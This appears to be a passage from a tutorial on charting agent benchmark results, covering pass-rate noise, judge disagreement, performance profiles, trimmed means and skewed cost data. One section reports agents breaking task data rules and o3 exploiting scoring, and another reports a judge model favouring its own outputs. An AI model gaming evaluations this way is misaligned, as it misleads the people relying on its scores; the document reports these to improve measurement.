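Milletarì and Kundu point out that observed pass rates mix real differences between tasks with the noise of a small number of runs. The noise pushes tasks towards the ends of the histogram. If the true pass rate is $p$, all $K$ runs agree with probability $p^K+(1-p)^K$:

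| True pass rate | 3 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 20% or 80% | 52% | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 10% or 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% | 35% |

With three runs, a quarter of the tasks with a true 50% pass rate look as if the agent always passes or always fails them. If true pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, all four bars of a three-run histogram would have the same expected height, and half of the tasks would appear perfectly consistent even though none of them is.

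This matters most for the bar at zero, which people readily interpret as a limit of the agent's ability. *AOI* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose cloud failures, ran 86 tasks five times each. Of these, 14 passed every time, 43 passed sometimes and 29 never passed. It describes the 29 as hard limits that call for changes to the system rather than more attempts. Some of them probably are, but an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will often fail it five times in a row.

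In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Modified versions of the agent then made 664 further attempts at those 83 tasks and passed 10 times, on 7 tasks. The paper doesn't attribute these passes to the modifications, because the original agent could have produced a few by chance.

A label such as "0 of 5" is therefore safer than "never solved". For dozens of tasks with about ten runs each, a row of dots with Wilson intervals is a good alternative. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office assistants in simulated workspaces, compared task averages from a 30-run pilot with those from its main evaluation. The correlation was 0.92, but the averages differed by more than 0.3 on 6 of 40 tasks, so the general order of difficulty was much more reliable than the average for any one task.

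### A grid of tasks and runs

A grid shows every result, laid out like the table of the five-task example, with a filled square for a pass. Sorting the rows by pass rate puts the easy tasks at the top. This is how six tasks and four runs might look for two agents with the same 50% average as A and B:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | ■ ■ ■ ■ | ■ ■ □ ■ |
| Task 2 | ■ ■ ■ ■ | ■ □ ■ ■ |
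| Task 3 | ■ ■ ■ ■ | □ ■ □ ■ |
| Task 4 | □ □ □ □ | ■ □ □ ■ |
| Task 5 | □ □ □ □ | □ □ ■ □ |
| Task 6 | □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ ■ |
| Benchmark runs | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 33%, 33%, 83% |

Agent A's grid has a clean boundary between solved and unsolved tasks, while agent B's has a speckled area. Sorting makes agent B's tasks appear to run from easy to hard, even though all six have the same true pass rate, so the grid needs the same caution as the histogram. If a figure has one grid per agent, the grids should all use the same task order, for example by average pass rate over all the agents, so that readers can follow a task from one grid to the next.

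Colour can show why a run failed. *ETA* (2026), which studies agents that grasp and place objects, lists the successes in ten runs for each of 40 tasks. It recommends publishing the reason each run ended, separating task failures, exhausted resources and faulty infrastructure. A block of timeouts in one column would be a good reason to check the machines before drawing conclusions about the agent.

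Shading the cells lets the grid show other kinds of score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) publishes the score of every run, and its grid shows that GPT-4o either solved a deduplication task or failed it, with few scores in between. Grids become hard to read beyond about a hundred tasks, and the histogram is clearer for 500 tasks.

### One dot per benchmark run

Showing how much the headline score varies requires a different chart, with one dot for each benchmark run and the mean and its confidence interval beside the dots. *AgentCue* (2026), which tests ways for several agents to organize their own work, gives the data for such a chart. With the simplest of three sets of guidelines, the agents solved 3, 6, 7, 7 and 5 of ten coding tasks in five runs, which the paper summarizes as 5.60 ± 1.67. Dots would draw attention to the first run, with three solved tasks,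 in which the agents submitted no code for five of the ten. Under the other two sets of guidelines, most of the missing submissions were also in the first run, so a shared cause is worth checking for.

The dots and the interval need separate labels. For $N$ fixed tasks and independent runs, the standard deviation of the dots follows the earlier formula, $\sqrt{(\text{average of }p(1-p))/N}$. The average in it equals

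$$\text{average of }p(1-p)=\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})-\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

This equation relates the dots to the histogram. The more the pass rates differ between tasks, the less the total score varies. Over 100 tasks, agent A's dots would all lie at exactly 50%, while agent B's would have a standard deviation of 5 points. Agent B is the worst case, and over 500 tasks its standard deviation would be 2.2 points, the ceiling given earlier.

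All twelve standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 tasks are below it, at 0.7 to 1.8 points. In a typical set of five runs, Devstral-2 with nano-agent had mixed results on 27% of tasks, and its standard deviation was 1.1 points. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had mixed results on more tasks, 37%, and as expected its standard deviation was larger, at 1.5 points.

GameLogicBench allows a more exact check. A task has mixed results in three runs with probability $1-p^3-(1-p)^3=3p(1-p)$, so a third of the share of mixed tasks estimates the average of $p(1-p)$. The last two columns of this table come from the formulas above:

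| Model | Mixed tasks | Published standard deviation | Predicted | Ceiling for its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 34.7% | 4.2 points | 4.0 points | 5.9 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.4% | 3.7 points | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Kimi-K3 | 36.1% | 3.7 points | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |

The agreement is closer than expected for standard deviations each computed from only three numbers. With so few benchmark runs, the prediction is usually the better estimate because it uses all 216 results. If many dots scatter much more widely than the formula predicts, the runs of different tasks were probably not independent.

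A mean with an interval does not show how many tasks had mixed results across runs. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran agents three times on 146 pass/fail problems in biology and reported 38.4% for Opus 4.5, with an interval of 31.3% to 45.4%. Readers can estimate that number roughly from the interval and the mean. The interval's width implies that the variance of the task averages was about 0.19, and $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ is 0.236, so the average of $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ was about 0.046. In three runs this quantity is 2/9 for a task with mixed results and 0 for any other task, so about a fifth of the tasks had mixed results. A histogram with four bars, one for each possible number of passes, would show this directly.

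### Graded levels

Many scoring rules have more than two levels, and the simplest suitable plot for them is a stacked bar for each agent, with segments ordered from the worst level to the best. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks with partial credit, charts outcomes this way. The models completed 4.6% to 14.0% of the tasks and earned only partial credit on 50.0% to 67.6%. An average score would merge these two kinds of result. If one boundary matters most, such as that between acceptable and unacceptable work, aligning the bars there makes the shares on both sides easy to compare.

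In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) used an 11-level scale. They gave each of nine models 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI agent, and three language models judged each of the 1,602 runs. The judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for eight qualities, such as scientific accuracy and communication, and for the work overall. Their instructions describe only levels 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10. An 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

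An average of graded scores gives a move from 7 to 8 the same weight as a move from 1 to 2, although work only becomes acceptable at 8. Suppose one agent always scores 7, and another scores 10 half the time and 3 the other half. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6.5, but only the second ever produces acceptable work. Which agent is better depends on how much each level is worth, which the scale's numbering doesn't establish. The ranking by average is the same however the levels are spaced, provided they stay in order, only if one agent has at least as large a share of runs at or above every level.

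The order of the two leading models in K-Bench depends on whether they are compared by average score or by share of successful runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher average overall score than Claude Opus 5, 8.04 against 7.61. But a majority of the judges considered the work fully successful in 75% of Claude Opus 5's runs, compared with 71% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### When judges disagree

The K-Bench judges scored the same runs but distributed their scores quite differently. These are the shares of all their scores, including those for the eight separate qualities:

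| Judge | 0–4 | 5–7 | 8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 35% | 22% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18% | 24% | 31% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 16% | 23% | 26% | 36% |

A figure of these results would have three stacked bars, one for each judge. Pooling them into one bar would hide that the share of acceptable scores ranges from 39% to 61% depending on the judge. Agreement also varied by subject, with two judges within a point of each other 91% of the time for communication but only 60% for scientific accuracy.

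A judge that is equally strict with every model shifts all the averages but not the differences between models. The three judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, but one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also under test. It gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Brueckner and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points after adjusting for its general strictness. That is about twice its lead over Claude Opus 5, and they treat the top of the ranking as unresolved.

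The published interval for Claude Opus 5 is 7.40 to 7.82, and none of the three judges' averages falls inside it. The bootstrap resampled tasks but kept the same three judges every time, so the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the choice of judges. Plotting each judge's average as a dot beside the mean would make this obvious. K-Bench has only one run of each request and one score from each judge, so the variation between reruns is unknown.

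Another option is to plot how many of the three judges accepted each run as fully successful. The count was zero for 46% of the runs, one for 14%, two for 21% and three for 19%. This avoids averaging the levels and shows how often the verdict depended on the choice of judge.

### Counting unstable tasks

A results table can report instability in its own column. DISTDEBUG-BENCH, by Jiang and colleagues, has a column for flaky bugs next to the average scores. For each of the 17 agents, between 12% and 30% of the 120 bugs were flaky. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo v2.5 Pro both found 62.0% of the faulty code on average, but Kimi had 33 flaky bugs and MiMo had 22. The paper also breaks the count down by type of bug report. When the report had no stack trace, GPT-5.5 had 12 flaky bugs out of 42 if the report did not name the faulty code, and 2 out of 16 if it named the exact function.

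The number of flaky tasks depends on the threshold of 0.2 for the difference between a bug's scores. If a bug has a single faulty block of code, an agent finds either all of it or nothing, so any difference between runs makes the bug flaky. If it has six blocks, finding one more or one fewer changes the score by only 0.17, which is below the threshold. The number of flaky tasks also tends to rise with the number of runs, as the range of scores does, so comparisons between agents need equal numbers of runs. An agent that fails every task on every run has no flaky tasks, so the column belongs next to the average and cannot replace it.

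## Plots for scores on a continuous scale

An agent's overall score can stay steady across rounds even when its rewards on individual tasks do not. In *Accelerate Bench*, the standard deviation of an agent's overall score across three rounds was 0.6 to 3.9 points, but its reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. Only a plot of individual runs shows this task-level variation, and the number of runs largely determines which type of plot will work.

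### Plots for a single task

For a handful of runs, the best plot shows each run as a dot along the score axis. Weissgerber, Savic and colleagues (2017), in *Data visualization, bar naked*, recommend dots for groups of ten or fewer, because summary statistics mean little for so few values. The five scores from the bootstrap example (0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90) form a cluster of four dots with one far above it. The mean, 0.35, falls in the gap between the cluster and the highest score.

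Overlapping dots hide how many runs had the same score. Many programs therefore add jitter, which moves each dot sideways by a random distance. *Teru Teru Bōzu* (2023), a study of charts that combine several views of the same data, criticizes jitter because the plot looks different each time it is redrawn, even if the data have not changed. Stacking the overlapping dots by a fixed rule avoids this and works well for 50 runs.

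Box plots need more data. *PlotsOfData*, a web app for drawing such charts, sets the minimum at ten observations. A box plot of the five scores would be pointless because it would just mark each score: a whisker ending at 0.10, a box from 0.20 to 0.30, a median line at 0.25 and an outlier at 0.90. Even with ten runs, the edges of the box are poorly estimated. The range from the lowest score to the sixth-lowest has only a 92% chance of containing the agent's true lower quartile.

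For larger samples, *Box Plots, Or Better!* argues that box plots should be the default for measurements of software performance. They show the median, the spread and the extremes at a glance, whereas violin plots can overwhelm readers with detail. The post makes an exception for data with several peaks. That exception matters for agents, which may find a good approach in some runs and miss it in others. Suppose two agents have these scores in nine runs:

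- 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9
- 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9

The two agents have identical box plots, with a box from 0.3 to 0.7, a median of 0.5 and whiskers at 0.1 and 0.9, although the second agent's scores cluster around two values.

A histogram can show the clusters if there are enough runs and the bins suit the data. Wide bins merge neighbouring clusters, and narrow ones produce gaps and spikes by chance. The position of the tallest bar can also depend on where the bins start. With bins of width 0.2, the tallest bar for the five scores covers 0.2 to 0.4 if the bins start at 0, and 0.1 to 0.3 if they start at 0.1. Sturges' rule, a common default that depends only on the number of observations, gives seven bins for 52 runs.

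A cumulative curve needs no bins. For every possible score, it shows the share of runs at or below that score, or the share above it. Each of $n$ runs adds a step of height $1/n$, so the curve contains every result and works with any number of runs. But clusters are harder to see, because they appear only as steep stretches separated by flatter ones.

### How violins create a false shape

A violin plot replaces each run with a small hill centred on its score and adds the hills together. The height of the resulting curve at score $x$ is

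$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right),$$

where $K$ is usually the normal curve and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the hills. The violin is this curve turned on its side and mirrored.

With few runs, the shape depends mostly on the bandwidth $h$. For the five scores, the usual default in R gives a bandwidth of 0.049, and the usual default in Python's plotting libraries gives 0.229. R's bandwidth produces two separate bulges, one around the four low scores and one at 0.90. Python's produces a single bulge with a long shoulder, which makes scores around 0.6 look common even though none of the five was near 0.6.

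The wider curve also extends past the limits of the scale. The highest score is 0.10 below the maximum of 1, less than half a bandwidth, so a third of its hill lies above 1. In total, 22% of the violin's area covers impossible scores, below 0 or above 1.

Some programs cut the violin off at the lowest and highest observed scores, as *Visualizing many distributions at once* describes. This removes the impossible values but still shows scores in the middle that no run received. Readers may also conclude that future runs cannot score outside the observed range.

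Larger samples do not remove the problem entirely. *Sea stack plots* compares smoothed curves for two samples of 50 observations, one bell-shaped and one with many zeros. The curve for the second has a much larger area, as if that sample contained more data. Violins are more useful with 50 runs than with five, but the individual scores should still be plotted on top of them, and the caption should give the number of runs and the bandwidth.

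### Building a performance profile

A row of dots for each task becomes unwieldy when a benchmark has dozens of tasks. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend a performance profile, a cumulative curve for the whole benchmark that they adapted from comparisons of optimization software. There are three steps:

1. Put the scores from all tasks on a common scale.
2. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and calculate the fraction of all task-run scores above it.
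3. Repeat this for every threshold and draw the results as a curve.

With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the height of the curve is

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n}>\tau],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n}>\tau]$ is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two agents, C and D, each attempt four tasks twice. A score of 0 means no improvement on a starting solution, and 1 means matching a human expert.

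| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.0, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Task 2 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Task 3 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Task 4 | 0.9, 2.0 | 0.6, 0.7 |

These are some points on their profiles:

| Threshold | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 88% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Agent D | 100% | 100% | 88% | 63% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

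At any threshold, each run either passes or fails, so the height of the curve is a pass rate. The stratified bootstrap can put a band around the curve. At each threshold, the band runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the curve's height over about 2,000 resamples. At a threshold of 0.55, agent C passes no runs of task 1, half the runs of tasks 2 and 3, and both runs of task 4. The band there runs from 25% to 75%.

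The band is pointwise, so the 95% applies to each threshold separately, and the chance that the whole true curve lies inside the band is lower. The bootstrap also fails to show uncertainty when results are unanimous. All of agent D's runs score at least 0.3, so its band has no width below that threshold. *RLiable* (Agarwal and Castro, 2021) is a free Python library that draws the profiles and their bands.

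### Reading the curves

The median of all the run scores is the threshold at which the curve crosses 50%. Agent D's curve crosses 50% at 0.5. Agent C's curve stays at 50% from 0.5 to 0.6, and its median is the midpoint, 0.55.

If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve. Each run in the example contributes a horizontal strip that is one eighth high and as long as its score, so their total area is the sum of the scores divided by eight. The areas are 0.60 for agent C and 0.50 for agent D.

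The two curves cross between 0.4 and 0.5. Agent D is more likely to exceed any threshold below 0.4, and agent C is more likely to exceed any from 0.5 up to 2. D therefore suits someone who needs a modest improvement every time, and C suits someone who can only use expert-level results. With eight runs of each agent, though, the crossing could easily be due to chance.

If one agent's curve is higher than another's at some thresholds and never lower, the first agent stochastically dominates the second. Its mean and median are at least as high, and it is at least as likely to reach any required score. Agarwal and colleagues found that such dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks. On 55 Atari games, with scores scaled so that an average human gets 1, the algorithm IQN seemed better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above but worse below 2.

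A performance profile doesn't show whether scores vary between tasks or between runs of the same task. An agent that always scores 0.2 on half the tasks and 0.8 on the rest has the same profile as one that scores 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability on every task. A second curve, showing the share of tasks whose average score exceeds each threshold, can distinguish the two agents. With many runs per task, the first agent's second curve matches its profile, while the second agent's drops steeply near 0.5.

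With few runs, the curve of task averages is less reliable than the profile of individual runs. Random variation between runs spreads the averages out, which biases the curve. A single run can also change the curve's height by $1/M$, but the profile's by at most $1/(MN)$. In the example, agent C's score of 2.0 raises its average for task 4 to 1.45. The curve of averages therefore puts a quarter of the tasks above expert level, although only one run in eight exceeded it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the profile of individual runs for this reason.

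### The interquartile mean and the optimality gap

When profiles cross, ranking the agents requires a summary statistic, and different statistics can give different rankings. One such statistic is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all the run scores. It equals twice the area to the left of the profile between the heights of 25% and 75%.

The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target $\gamma$, usually 1:

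$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\;\gamma-x_{m,n}).$$

For scores of 0 or more, this is the area above the curve between 0 and the target. A smaller area is better, and scores above the target don't reduce it further.

| Summary | Agent C | Agent D | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | C |
| Median of run scores | 0.55 | 0.50 | C |
| Median of task averages | 0.45 | 0.50 | D |
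| Interquartile mean | 0.45 | 0.50 | D |
| Optimality gap | 0.525 | 0.500 | D |

Agent C has the higher mean because of one score of 2.0; its other seven runs average 0.40. Its median run score depends only on the two middle scores, 0.5 and 0.6, and would stay the same if the three lowest were all zero. The interquartile mean averages 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, so it includes a poor run, the 0.1, that the median leaves out, and it excludes the 2.0. The median over runs also gives a different result from the median over tasks, so a chart that reports a median should show which one it is.

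Agarwal and colleagues found that two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on the Atari game James Bond. A score of 50 on one of 55 games adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as human-level play on every game would. *SUN* (2026), a study of programs that learn by exploring, reports a method that ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. The method collapsed in some runs of the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean left those runs out.

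A method can have a higher interquartile mean than another and still fail to beat it on many tasks. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports interquartile means of 0.96 for its new method and 0.84 for an established one, but the new method did better on only 15 of 26 games. The paper also plots performance profiles, which show the range of scores the gain came from.

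The optimality gap adds information to the mean only if some runs exceed the target. If the target is the maximum score of 1, the gap is one minus the mean.

With three runs of a single task, a quarter of the data is less than one run. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) handles this with fractional weights. If $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ are the scores in increasing order, the interquartile mean is

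$$\frac{0.25R_1+R_2+0.25R_3}{1.5}.$$

Software that removes only whole scores would remove none of the three and return the ordinary mean. Plotting the three scores as dots summarizes the runs at least as well as either version.

### What trimming discards

The interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of runs, so it can miss an outcome that occurs in fewer than a quarter of them. These rare outcomes are sometimes the most important, and leaving them out would make an algorithm that occasionally fails catastrophically look safe. Patterson and colleagues found such failures with the learning algorithm DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In a simulated moon landing, some copies flew away and accumulated enormous penalties. In another environment, a few learned to jump off a cliff immediately, every time.

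Rare successes can disappear in the same way. *ResearchGym*, which tests agents on research problems from published papers, found that an agent using GPT-5 improved on the supplied baselines in only one of 15 evaluations. But in one run it beat the solution from a Spotlight paper at a leading machine learning conference. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), agents investigating altered language models occasionally identified the correct pattern and received exceptionally high grades. If someone can recognize a good result and discard the others, these runs may be the main reason to use the agent.

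Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for collections of very different tasks. Some Atari games are almost trivial and others nearly impossible, so trimming the highest and lowest scores leaves mostly the games that distinguish the algorithms. But trimming can also remove entire tasks. In the example, it drops both of agent C's runs on task 4, its best task.

Reporting a tail separately therefore makes sense when its results matter. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the lowest quarter of runs, which is 0.05 for agent C and 0.35 for agent D. Another option is the share of runs above a meaningful threshold, which is a single point on the profile. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis agents, reports the average score relative to a baseline solution and the percentage of runs that score above −5%. Its average covers only runs with a valid submission, so readers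 also need the number of invalid ones.

### How the common scale changes the curve

Putting tasks on a common scale usually means choosing two reference scores for each task and calculating

$$x=\frac{\text{raw score}-\text{low reference}}{\text{high reference}-\text{low reference}}.$$

The choice of reference scores never changes which agent leads on a single task, but it changes how much each task counts in the mean. If the high reference for task 4 were the best score ever recorded instead of an expert's, and four times as far above the low reference, agent C's scores on that task would fall to 0.225 and 0.5, and agent D's to 0.15 and 0.175. The means would become 0.33 for C and 0.38 for D, so their order would reverse even though the runs were the same.

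A high reference only slightly above the low one causes the opposite problem, because the small denominator turns a modest gain into a very large normalized score. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games, many researchers divided each algorithm's scores by those of an older algorithm called PPO. Agarwal and colleagues found that this gave the distribution a long upper tail, so the means depended heavily on a few games. They recommend using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead, which also allows comparisons with methods unrelated to PPO.

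Some profiles compare agents with the best competitor on each task. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), a test of language-model agents on machine learning problems, plots the fraction of tasks on which a model comes within a factor $\tau$ of the best model. *LLM-First Search* (2025) uses a similar curve with a logarithmic scale and summarizes it by the area underneath. If $r_m$ is the best agent's score on task $m$ divided by this agent's score, the height of the basic curve is

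$$\rho(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[r_m\le\tau].$$

This curve rises from left to right, whereas the profile of absolute scores falls. The two plots can also lead to different conclusions about which agent is better. For the task averages of agents C and D, D's curve is never below C's, although their profiles of absolute scores cross. D's score is within a factor of 2.3 of the better score on every task, while C's is worse by a factor of 7 on task 1. Adding a stronger competitor would lower the existing agents' curves even if their results stayed the same, so these curves are hard to compare between papers.

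Agarwal and colleagues offer a version of the plot that stretches the horizontal axis to give more space to the scores where most runs lie. The stretching leaves the scores unchanged and makes differences in that range easier to see, but the area under the curve no longer represents the mean.

### Rule-breaking runs at the top

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka charted their 52-run experiment to show the spread of runs separately from the uncertainty of the mean. Each of the six agents has its own row, with one mark for every run that followed the task's data rules. A black dot and bar show the mean and its 95% interval, two red dots show the 10th and 90th percentiles, and a grey bar covers the full range. A dotted line marks the original program's score. The right end of each row lists the standard deviation, the number of runs that followed the rules, and the share of the 52 runs that broke a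 rule.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five had added the labelled evaluation data to their training data, and scored 0.7855 to 0.8293. The other five had calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict, and scored 0.7116 to 0.8036. The best score from a run that followed the rules was 0.7695. None of the agents had seen the hidden test data, so the high scores may reflect real gains from using information the rules prohibited.

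Including these runs would raise the typical standard deviation within an agent from 0.0107 to 0.0133. It would also change which scaffold ranks first with each model. Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash had five violations, and counting them would raise its mean from 0.7379 to 0.7427, moving it past OpenCode into first place. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, Hermes would overtake pi, 0.7459 to 0.7455.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that the evaluation organization METR had a similar problem with OpenAI's o3. METR found that o3 had exploited the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. Counting those attempts would have put its score well beyond that of human experts.

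A median or interquartile mean would be less affected by a few rule-breaking runs, but it would also make them easy to overlook. A box plot might show them as outliers without showing why. A better solution is to plot each rule-breaking run at its actual score with a distinct symbol, such as a red cross, and leave it out of the mean, interval and percentiles. The caption should state how many runs broke each rule. The chart by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gives the share of violations but omits the runs, so readers cannot see that the rule-breaking runs had the highest scores.

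Researchers should check every run, not only the suspiciously good ones. One of the ten rule-breaking runs scored 0.7116, below the original program's 0.7148, so checking only the top scores would have missed it. Removing only the high-scoring violations would also bias the mean downwards. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced how every delivered program used the data, then read the code behind each warning and found that several flagged programs had broken no rules.

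For someone deciding whether to use an agent, a result that breaks the rules is a failed attempt, so the share of usable results belongs beside the scores. Among the six agents, that share ranged from 90% (Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash) to 100%.

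## Plots for cost, running time and step counts

Costs, running times and step counts tend to have a long upper tail. They cannot fall below zero, but they can rise far above their usual values when an agent gets stuck and keeps working until something stops it. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mean and median token use in 90 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The mean was higher in 89 of them, and in the three most skewed it was roughly seven to twelve times the median. For the model Qwen3.6 in the scaffold pi on 45 SWE-bench tasks, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total.

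Limits on time, steps or tokens cut off the upper tail of these distributions. In *MorpheusAI* (2026), where agents build computer models of living tissue, the median run with GPT-6.1 Sol took 70 minutes, and 4 of 225 runs reached the four-hour limit. The time those four runs would have taken without the limit is unknown.

Hard tasks also lengthen the tail. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run of a coding problem generally used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest run of the same problem. Differences between problems can be much larger. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five models on 100 programming problems in four languages and found that the choice of problem explained 73% to 97% of the variance in the logarithm of token use, depending on the model. A plot that pools all tasks therefore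 mostly shows differences between tasks, so a plot of run-to-run variation needs a separate row for each task.

### Mean, median or high percentile

Suppose ten runs of one task cost $0.40, $0.50, $0.50, $0.60, $0.70, $0.80, $0.90, $1.10, $1.50 and $13.00.

| Summary | Value | 95% percentile bootstrap interval | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $2.00 | $0.63 to $4.51 | Planning a budget |
| Median | $0.75 | $0.50 to $1.20 | Describing a typical run |
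| 95th percentile | $7.83 or $13.00 | Too few runs | Describing the worst cases |

The mean is the right figure for budgeting, because the total bill is the mean cost times the number of runs. With a mean of $2.00, the expected bill for 1,000 runs is $2,000, while using the median of $0.75 would give only $750. But nine of the ten runs cost less than the mean, so the median is a better guide to what a user will usually pay for a run.

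The $13.00 run makes the interval for the mean wide. Ten runs are too few to tell whether such runs occur once in 100 attempts or once in five. If the other costs are typical, the true mean is about $0.90 in the first case and about $3.20 in the second.

Comparing medians can give a different result from comparing means. Wu and colleagues report medians in their main results because a few hard problems inflate the means, and give the means in an appendix for readers who are planning a budget. With Qwen3.6, Python runs produced a median of 2,830 output tokens and a mean of 18,786. OCaml's median was three times Python's, but its mean was only 12% higher. With GPT-5.5, OCaml had the highest median of the four languages and Rust had the highest mean.

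Someone who uses an agent every day will also encounter its worst cases. One run in 20 costs more than the 95th percentile, but ten runs provide almost no information about that percentile. Common software gives either $7.83 or $13.00 for the example, depending on how it interpolates between the two highest costs. There is a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) that all ten runs cost less than the true 95th percentile, and a percentile bootstrap interval would then lie entirely below it. A 95% chance that at least one run exceeds the true value requires 59 runs. With ten runs, it is better to report the highest cost and label it "maximum of 10 runs".

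### Logarithmic axes and error bars

On a linear axis from $0 to $13, nine of the ten runs would fall in the first 12% of the width. A logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal space, so the distance from $0.50 to $1 is the same as from $5 to $10. Dots work well on it for a handful of runs, and cumulative curves for dozens or more. Bars are unsuitable because a logarithmic axis has no zero, so their length would depend on where the axis starts. A run that cost nothing, perhaps because it crashed before the first model call, needs a separate mark at the edge.

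Step counts are whole numbers, and many runs can share the same one. In SpatialBench, Workman and colleagues' benchmark of biology problems, the Claude and GPT models took only two or three steps on average. A bar for each number of steps shows such data more clearly than overlapping dots. A separate last bar can hold the runs that reached the step limit.

Symmetric error bars work poorly for skewed data. The normal formula gives the ten-run mean an interval of $2.00 ± $2.40, which starts at −$0.40. Cutting the bar off at zero removes the impossible values, but the upper end is still too low for a distribution with such a long tail. Mean latency and mean cost are among the measures for which Indeed prefers the bootstrap to the normal formula. Even so, a bootstrap interval from ten skewed results is probably too narrow.

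Another method takes the logarithm of each cost, calculates a $t$ interval and converts the ends back to dollars. The resulting interval is always positive, but it is for the geometric mean. For the ten runs it is $0.47 to $1.96, which excludes the ordinary mean of $2.00. A reader who multiplied the interval by 1,000 to budget for 1,000 runs would probably underestimate the bill.

### Runs that stop at a limit

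When a four-hour limit stops a run before the agent completes the task, four hours is the correct figure for calculating the run's cost under that limit, but not for its time to success. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) defines time to success as the number of interactions until the agent completes the task, or infinity if it never does. The stopped run shows only that success would have taken longer than the limit, so statisticians call its time to success right-censored.

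Recording stopped runs at the limit makes the mean too low, though it may leave the percentiles unchanged. In *MorpheusAI*, fewer than 2% of the GPT-6.1 Sol runs reached the limit, so even the 95th percentile of running time would be the same without the limit. The problem is worse when limits affect one group more than another. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 51 of Gemma's 100 OCaml runs ended at a time or turn limit, compared with 18 of its Python runs. The researchers recorded only the tokens each of these runs had used before it was stopped, so their estimate that Gemma uses 1.44 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python is probably too low.

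Dropping the stopped runs hides failures. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) gave four agents 40 tasks in summarizing clinical evidence, with a cap of 40 messages. The agents' average scores on submitted answers were similar, from 0.56 to 0.64. But one agent submitted 39 answers and another only 20, and 43 of the 160 runs ended without an answer. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) avoids this problem with stacked bars that separate solved runs, runs that reached the time limit, runs that reached the step limit and wrong submissions.

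A survival curve, also called a Kaplan-Meier curve, uses the stopped runs without inventing a finishing time for them. It estimates the share of runs that have not yet succeeded at each moment:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of successes at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number of runs still going just before it. Suppose six runs have a limit of 60 minutes:

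| Minute | What happens | Runs still going just before | Share without success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One run succeeds | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 20 | One run stops because its machine fails | 5 | 83% |
| 30 | One run succeeds | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 45 | One run succeeds | 3 | 63% × 2/3 = 42% |
| 60 | Two runs reach the limit | 2 | 42% |

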